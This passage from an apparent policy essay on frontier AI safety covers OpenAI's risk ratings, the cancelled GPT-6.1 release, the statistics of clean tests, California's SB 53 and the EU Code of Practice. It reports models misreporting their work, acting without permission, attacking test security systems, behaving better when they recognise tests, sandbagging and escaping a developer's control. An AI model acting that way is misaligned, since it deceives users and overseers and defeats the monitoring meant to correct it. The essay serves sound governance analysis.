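The test scores alone do not explain the timing. *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's evaluations as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released that April without a High rating. The reason may be that an agent with a web browser can do more harm than a chatbot with the same scores. Or OpenAI may have been just as unsure about o3 and should have applied the precaution sooner. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations,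 because the company decides when its doubts are serious enough to require the precaution.

*Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and for describing its tests in detail. The AI Lab Watch post was more critical, because OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that its framework required for High models, and the requirement was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim to have met it. In August 2025 OpenAI applied the same precautionary rating, in almost the same words, to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

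Anthropic's policy made uncertainty itself a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas OpenAI described its caution as a choice. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

### Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, given its strong results in early tests. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release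 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The doubt ended less than four weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. If OpenAI had waited for this proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker ones.

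OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

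OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, after the Journal's report (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

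The public therefore learned what kinds of faults OpenAI had found, but not how serious they were. In the remarks the press quoted, Jain did not say how often the model deceived users, what rate would have been acceptable or how many tests the company had run. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so cancelling the release also removed the usual occasion for publishing these details. The quoted remarks also left unclear whether staff would keep using GPT-6.1 internally, where an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do damage.

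OpenAI still deserves some credit. It gave up a product that was close to launch and more capable than the one it was already selling, and it disclosed its faults. A rival that found the same faults in its own model and released it without mentioning them might look safer to customers. This is an argument for requiring every developer to report such results, including for models it never releases.

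### How much a clean test can prove

Good results are harder to interpret than GPT-6.1's bad results, which were fairly easy to act on. For example, OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and the still older GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard or impossible hacking tasks, where the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that these figures describe behaviour in tests without the usual cyber safeguards, not in normal use.

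Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model's true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A model that misbehaves in 1% of uses would therefore pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This means the tests put an upper limit of about 1% on the true rate, at 95% confidence. The 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, a shortcut called the rule of three.

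The true rate could be far below 1%, or zero. But the tests do not exclude 1%, and at that rate a million uses would produce 10,000 incidents. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests. The tests would also have to be independent, because the developer may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one task than from a single test.

The calculation also assumes that the model misbehaves as often in tests as it does in use. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, the 1% limit applies only to tests. In peralice's small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, the line about a benchmark cut cheating roughly fivefold. If the same ratio held here, a limit of 1% in tests would allow a rate of about 5% in use, or 50,000 incidents in a million. Nobody knows the ratio for other models and tasks. A model that always recognised tests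 and behaved well in them could pass any number of them and still misbehave often in use. Running three million tests instead of 300 would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model misbehaves in tests.

### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for trusting tests over explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London argued that where knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in medicine, careful evidence that a system gives accurate results can matter more than an account of how it produces them. Others had held that doctors should not rely on AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, but London pointed out that medicine has never held its own treatments to that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it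 relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. Meanwhile, some treatments that made sense in theory turned out in trials to be useless or harmful.

A trial is informative only if the thing tested behaves the same way afterwards. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial. Patients know they are in one and may feel better simply because they expect to, so researchers give some of them a placebo and do not tell them which treatment they are getting. Developers have no equally dependable way to keep a model from detecting a test. A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months or weeks. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and by the end of the month it had cancelled the next version because that version was worse.

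London's argument succeeds against a blanket ban on systems that nobody can explain. It works best for a tool with one job, such as reading mammograms, where researchers can compare its answers with what later happened to the patients. London also wanted regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which it had proved accurate. That condition is hard to apply to a frontier model, because people use it for thousands of tasks that nobody tested, and some try to misuse it.

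Astra's attacks on the browser worked whether or not the model knew it was in a test. The results of testing a separate safeguard, such as whether a classifier blocks a known jailbreak, depend little on the model's choices. But to trust reassuring results about how a model will choose to behave, a developer also needs evidence from ordinary use.

Medicine relies on evidence gathered after a drug is approved, because trials miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports and can withdraw a drug. This works reasonably well when the first reports concern a few patients and the regulator can act before many more are harmed, but it would help little if the first sign of an AI model's dangerous capability were an epidemic.

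### How the companies' rules changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly because of cases like Opus 4. The company said its models had approached some thresholds, but tests hadn't clearly shown whether they had crossed them. It had applied the safeguards anyway, but it said such ambiguous evidence had done little to persuade governments and other companies to act. The new policy relies less on fixed thresholds and more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic must use all the evidence to argue how large the danger is. It also separates what Anthropic promises to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

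The rewrite weakened an important commitment. Earlier versions said Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new one no longer commits the company to pausing if competitors carry on, on the grounds that the world could become less safe if only careful developers stopped. That may be true, but a company's caution now depends partly on its view of its rivals, which outsiders find hard to check. A risk report at least gives readers an argument to criticise, whereas a pass or fail against a threshold could hide how close the decision was.

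Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed, so precaution took more computing than it had for the two models in 2025.

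On the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines on when training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer that did not know whether a run was safe would have to explain why it should continue anyway. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

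OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, so that a mistaken test result need not lead directly to harm. OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Before staff can use an Astra-class model internally, it must pass an alignment evaluation, which OpenAI introduced while preparing GPT-6 Astra. The company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported. OpenAI had learned from an incident in July that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.

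These layers make a developer less dependent on any one test, but they can share a weakness. A model that hides its intentions in an alignment evaluation may also hide them from a monitor, particularly if the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That figure is useful and checkable, but it doesn't include the time a person or a monitor takes to notice a problem.

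## California's disclosure law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the safety rules described so far, and for years either company could have broken its own rules without breaking the law. California changed this on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The Act lets the largest developers decide how to manage severe risks, but requires them to publish their method and follow it. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of not following its published method.

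### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to advise on a new approach. Wiener's next attempt was SB 53, which a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis described as "much narrower" than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

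The central recommendation of the experts' June 2025 report was to "trust but verify". Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check what the companies say.

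Anthropic made a similar proposal in July 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53. It wanted a law requiring only the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, issue a system card with each new model, and tell the truth about whether they were following their frameworks. Anthropic opposed fixed government standards for testing because test methods go out of date within months. SB 53 contains all the main elements of this proposal, and it was easy for Anthropic to support because the company was already doing most of what the law would require.

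Singer and colleagues say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. John Bailey makes a similar case in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

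Collecting evidence first postpones stronger measures, and is worthwhile only if the evidence is good and arrives in time. California has limited means of checking the evidence. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The later jobs of the report's contributors suggest that few people can do this work. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

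### Who must disclose what

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each did a million billion a second. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

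| What the developer must disclose | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | The public | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large | The public | By the time of release |
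| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident | All | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. But the Act only requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject. For example, the developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the Act sets no minimum number of assessments and no standard for the assessors' independence.

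The transparency report for a new model can be part of a system card. It must summarise the risk assessments that the framework called for, give their results and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 also largely settles whether an experimental release such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as deployment. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still invoke that exception for an experimental release, but that would be hard to argue for a free app that anyone can use.

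### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives reports of critical safety incidents. The Act defines four kinds of incident, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed.

The first kind is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. A theft that hurt nobody would not be reportable, even if it gave a hostile government one of the most capable models in the world. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon. The authorities would probably already know about harm on that scale. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. An escaped model that only damaged computer systems would not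 qualify under this part of the definition.

Only the fourth kind could give an early warning. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A coding model that falsified its logs to hide from its monitor might qualify, but one that deceived a customer would not. The deception also has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, since researchers would otherwise have to report every successful experiment on deception. This exclusion is sensible, but developers do most of their looking in tests. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the definition did not cover OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the first major case of agents escaping a developer's control.

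The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents, which could make it look safer than a more careful rival. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary.

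New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same general design but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A 72-hour report will often contain less information than one written after two weeks, but it gives the state a better chance to act while the incident is ongoing. Illinois has since enacted a law that also combines published frameworks with incident reporting.

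### Honest mistakes and broken promises

Developers regulated by SB 53 make statements about systems they do not fully understand. The law prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their framework. These prohibitions do not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

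Suppose a company writes that its tests found no sign that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a later study shows that it could. If the company believed its result and the tests were sound by the standards of the time, it has not broken the law. A claim that the model *cannot* give such help would be harder to defend, particularly if the company knew that the model had recognised that it was being tested. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to describe their doubts accurately. It does not protect a careless statement, even a sincere one, because the statement must be reasonable as well as honest.

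The good-faith exception covers only a developer's statements. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the Act has no such exception for that. A company that sincerely misread its framework might therefore have a defence for saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", so it largely excludes dangers that nobody has anticipated. This is a reasonable limit on blame, but it means the Act does little about the weakness Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks, which seldom explain how to look for unknown risks.

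Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company just large enough to count as a large developer, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't. The Act also does not give people injured by a model a right to sue under it, although it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

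### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, including one in which it completed 80% of the simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an AI security firm.

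A model that is good at hacking might be able to disable the sandboxes and monitors its developer uses to control it. For models rated High in cybersecurity, but not for those rated High only in biology, OpenAI's framework therefore listed "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are measures to contain a model that works against its developer's intentions while many employees are using it.

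The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without putting these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). The company had already said in the model's system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

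The framework's wording partly supports both sides. The entry that lists the safeguards does not mention autonomy. But the entry next to it, which describes the danger, says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could threaten the company's handling of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI treats this description as a condition for requiring the safeguards. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any of the main risk categories. This could mean that a High rating is enough by itself, or that the report is due only when the model also has long-range autonomy.

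In April 2025, long before the dispute, an outside reader, Stein-Perlman, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This suggests that the Midas Project's interpretation was the more natural one, but also that a careful reader could doubt it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

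Even on OpenAI's interpretation, it needed grounds for believing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied instead on indirect measures, such as a test of how well models complete command-line tasks, and on expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not settle the question, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

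OpenAI therefore resolved two doubts about the same model in opposite directions. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this reliably. On OpenAI's own interpretation, the second assumption made the additional safeguards unnecessary. OpenAI had some basis for treating the two differently, since the model had passed every threshold in its hacking tests, while its substitute tests and experts suggested the model lacked long-range autonomy. But without a threshold for autonomy, outsiders could not tell how much evidence would have changed OpenAI's mind.

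OpenAI's defence depended heavily on the safeguards not being required. The company had been monitoring its employees' use of its coding models for five months and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring therefore could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on its safeguards for internal use. If the framework did require such safeguards, this admission would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had them.

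### Who decides what a company's rule means

The dispute exposed a difficulty with making companies' own rules binding. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it knows best what it intended, but it also gains if the courts accept its account. If a developer can wait until it releases a model to explain what its framework meant, the framework will not constrain it much. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework, but it requires courts to interpret the Act itself liberally, in line with its purposes. The attorney general could argue that this favours the interpretation that better protects the public.

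SB 53 lets a developer change, or even weaken, its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could simply have revised the wording before releasing the model, as the Midas Project said it should have. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. OpenAI could reply that it found the problem late and disclosed it in the system card. A court would then have to decide whether the note clarified the old rule or replaced it.

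The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Confidentiality can protect an inquiry and a company that has done nothing wrong, but it also kept the public from knowing whether anyone with legal power had asked OpenAI to justify its interpretation. In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

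Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims and dangerous development practices, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). But the front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so an argument based on SB 53 is still possible. The choice of older laws suggests that general laws may be at least as useful to a prosecutor as one written for frontier AI.

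### A separate framework for legal compliance

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under SB 53 and designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The company kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, but a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may now be harder to enforce under SB 53.

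The new framework sorts models into three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if it roughly matches a human expert's work on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially.

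In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law again. The company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. Nolan and Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

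This reply is somewhat persuasive for cyberattacks. The top two tiers in the new framework have nearly the same descriptions as the High and Critical levels in the old one. A reader who knew that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical could work out that it belonged in the third tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no general rating for loss of control, so readers could not work out the loss-of-control tier from the system card. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments its framework calls for, along with the results. But OpenAI's framework provides for tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", so the company might argue that assigning a loss-of-control tier was not yet practicable.

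This answer would be truthful if nobody yet knew how to measure the risk. It would be more useful in the system card than in a later argument about compliance. If OpenAI had written there that it had tried to assign a tier and could not, and explained why it released the model anyway, readers would have learned something important about the limits of the company's knowledge.

### Models that only employees use

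Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and a risky model can do damage then. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that employees using a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods had seen unwanted behaviour that the company's deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, improved the safeguards and then restored access. It chose to disclose this publicly. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model until the developer makes it available to a third party.

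The Act addresses risks from internal use through the quarterly summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services, which are exempt from requests under California's public records law. The Act allows the office to share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the summaries. The office's annual report covers only incidents. The Act gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, so if a summary is vague, the office may have little information about the risks.

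Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that companies should apply their safety frameworks to internal deployment and share information about their internal systems with selected outsiders, including governments. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows what kinds of information would be useful. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring covered all internal use of its Codex coding tool with "standard scaffolds", the usual software through which employees ran the models. This leaves open whether it monitored employees who used other software. OpenAI also disclosed that the monitoring could not prevent harm, which matters more than the general fact that monitoring exists. A regulator would also want to know which systems the model could change and what misbehaviour the monitors had caught.

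Some of this information could help a thief or an attacker, which is a good reason to give it to the state in confidence. It is less clear why the public should not know how long a company has been using an unreleased model, or whether any monitor can stop the model before it acts.

### Does the law produce safety or paperwork?

Critics of SB 53 say that companies can comply with it by writing documents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill and dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Even Johnston, who wants the Act enforced, told Nolan and Forlini that, for companies, it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

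The Midas Project used OpenAI's published documents to identify an apparent breach within five days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. Before 2026, such a finding could have embarrassed the company, but under SB 53 the breach itself could be a violation that carries a penalty. Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company changes its rules. This makes strong rules harder to abandon quietly, though it doesn't improve weak ones.

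The same dispute also supports the critics. A company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to replace it with a vague one. OpenAI's later framework, with its exploratory tiers and its reference to what is practicable, shows how little a company needs to commit to. The wording may have an innocent explanation, since some of these risks are hard to measure. But a law that punishes broken promises and sets no minimum standard exposes the most cautious companies to the greatest risk of fines, because they have promised the most.

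Regulators could reduce this problem by refusing to accept frameworks that are too vague to follow. SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to publish a "compliant document", so the attorney general could argue that a framework with no usable thresholds does not comply. It is unknown whether a court would agree. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

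### The limits of whistleblower protection

A company's employees are often the only people who know whether it is following its framework. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

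Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order against the developer and may recover legal fees if they win.

These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who builds training software and sees a monitor fail might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. People outside safety roles also notice problems, and they may want to report a decision that the safety staff approved.

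California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside its own scheme to report violations of the Act. The general law should therefore protect the engineer if they believe the company has broken its published framework. The engineer has less protection if the company has followed its framework but the framework is inadequate.

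The limits on protection matter more when it is uncertain whether a model is dangerous. An employee may believe that a company's tests are too weak to settle the question, without being able to show that the model is dangerous. That is a serious warning, but it may not amount to reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger. Broader protection could lead to more mistaken reports and take up companies' time. But the Act directs reports to the authorities or to people inside the company, so a mistaken report would not have to become a public accusation.

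### Trade secrets

Developers also object that mandatory disclosure can give competitors valuable information. SB 53 allows them to redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not require anyone to check whether a redaction was justified, although the attorney general might obtain the unredacted version in a lawsuit.

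A lawsuit over AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, tested this objection. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. Unlike SB 53, it has no general exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the state was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak.

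In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. The judge accepted that details about training data could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets, or its methods of preparing them, were distinctive enough to qualify. This was an early ruling about one company's evidence and a different law, so it does not settle how far a state can require disclosure. It does suggest that a company needs to identify the secret it would lose, not just claim that AI is a competitive industry.

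Safety disclosures can usually avoid the most sensitive information. A competitor could learn something from the exact design of a classifier or from how a developer generated its training data. It would gain much less from learning that OpenAI had no reliable test for long-range autonomy, or that its internal monitoring could not stop an action in progress. Such admissions may embarrass a company or help someone suing it, but that does not make them trade secrets.

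## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

California's law relies mainly on publication, while the European Union (EU) relies more on a regulator that receives material the public never sees. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how a company can meet those duties. A company that follows the Code must explain to the regulator in writing why its model's risks are acceptable and allow for what it does not know.

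### The legal duties and the Code

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the provider's duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

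The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is low enough. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, spent nine months drafting more detailed guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments covering the four duties. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and a provider can comply with the law in other ways. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

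### Identifying and analysing the risks

A company that has signed the Code must have a safety framework in place at least two weeks before releasing a new flagship model and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy, according to the full text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The company must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a whole population. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, shows that California's list has no equivalent of harmful manipulation. The company must then use evidence from past incidents and similar models to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it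 writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen.

Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It must include open-ended tests that look for "unexpected behaviours", and its testers must try at least as hard as a relevant criminal or attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. They must also reduce the chance that the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests.

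The tests need "external validity", meaning their results should be a good guide to how the model behaves outside them. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, threatens this because the model may behave differently during tests. The Code lists this ability as a possible source of risk but offers no solution. It suggests that companies document how the test environment differs from the real world, which would help the AI Office judge a result but would not make the model behave normally during the test.

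### Safety margins and the decision to stop

Under the Code, the company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. For the four required risks, it must define "measurable" tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin that accounts for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The margin should cover, for example, the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that someone will get around the safeguards. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

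In a hypothetical example, a company's next tier for cyberattacks starts at a 60% success rate on a set of simulated attacks, and its new model scores 50%. But the scores of the company's last two models rose by 15 percentage points after release, when users gave them better tools. If the company added a margin of 15 points, the new model would be at 65%, and the company would have to treat it as having reached the tier. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so a company that chose five points instead would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

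The company may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it cannot determine this, including because it is unsure, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also hold back the release, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model. These duties also apply if the company can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

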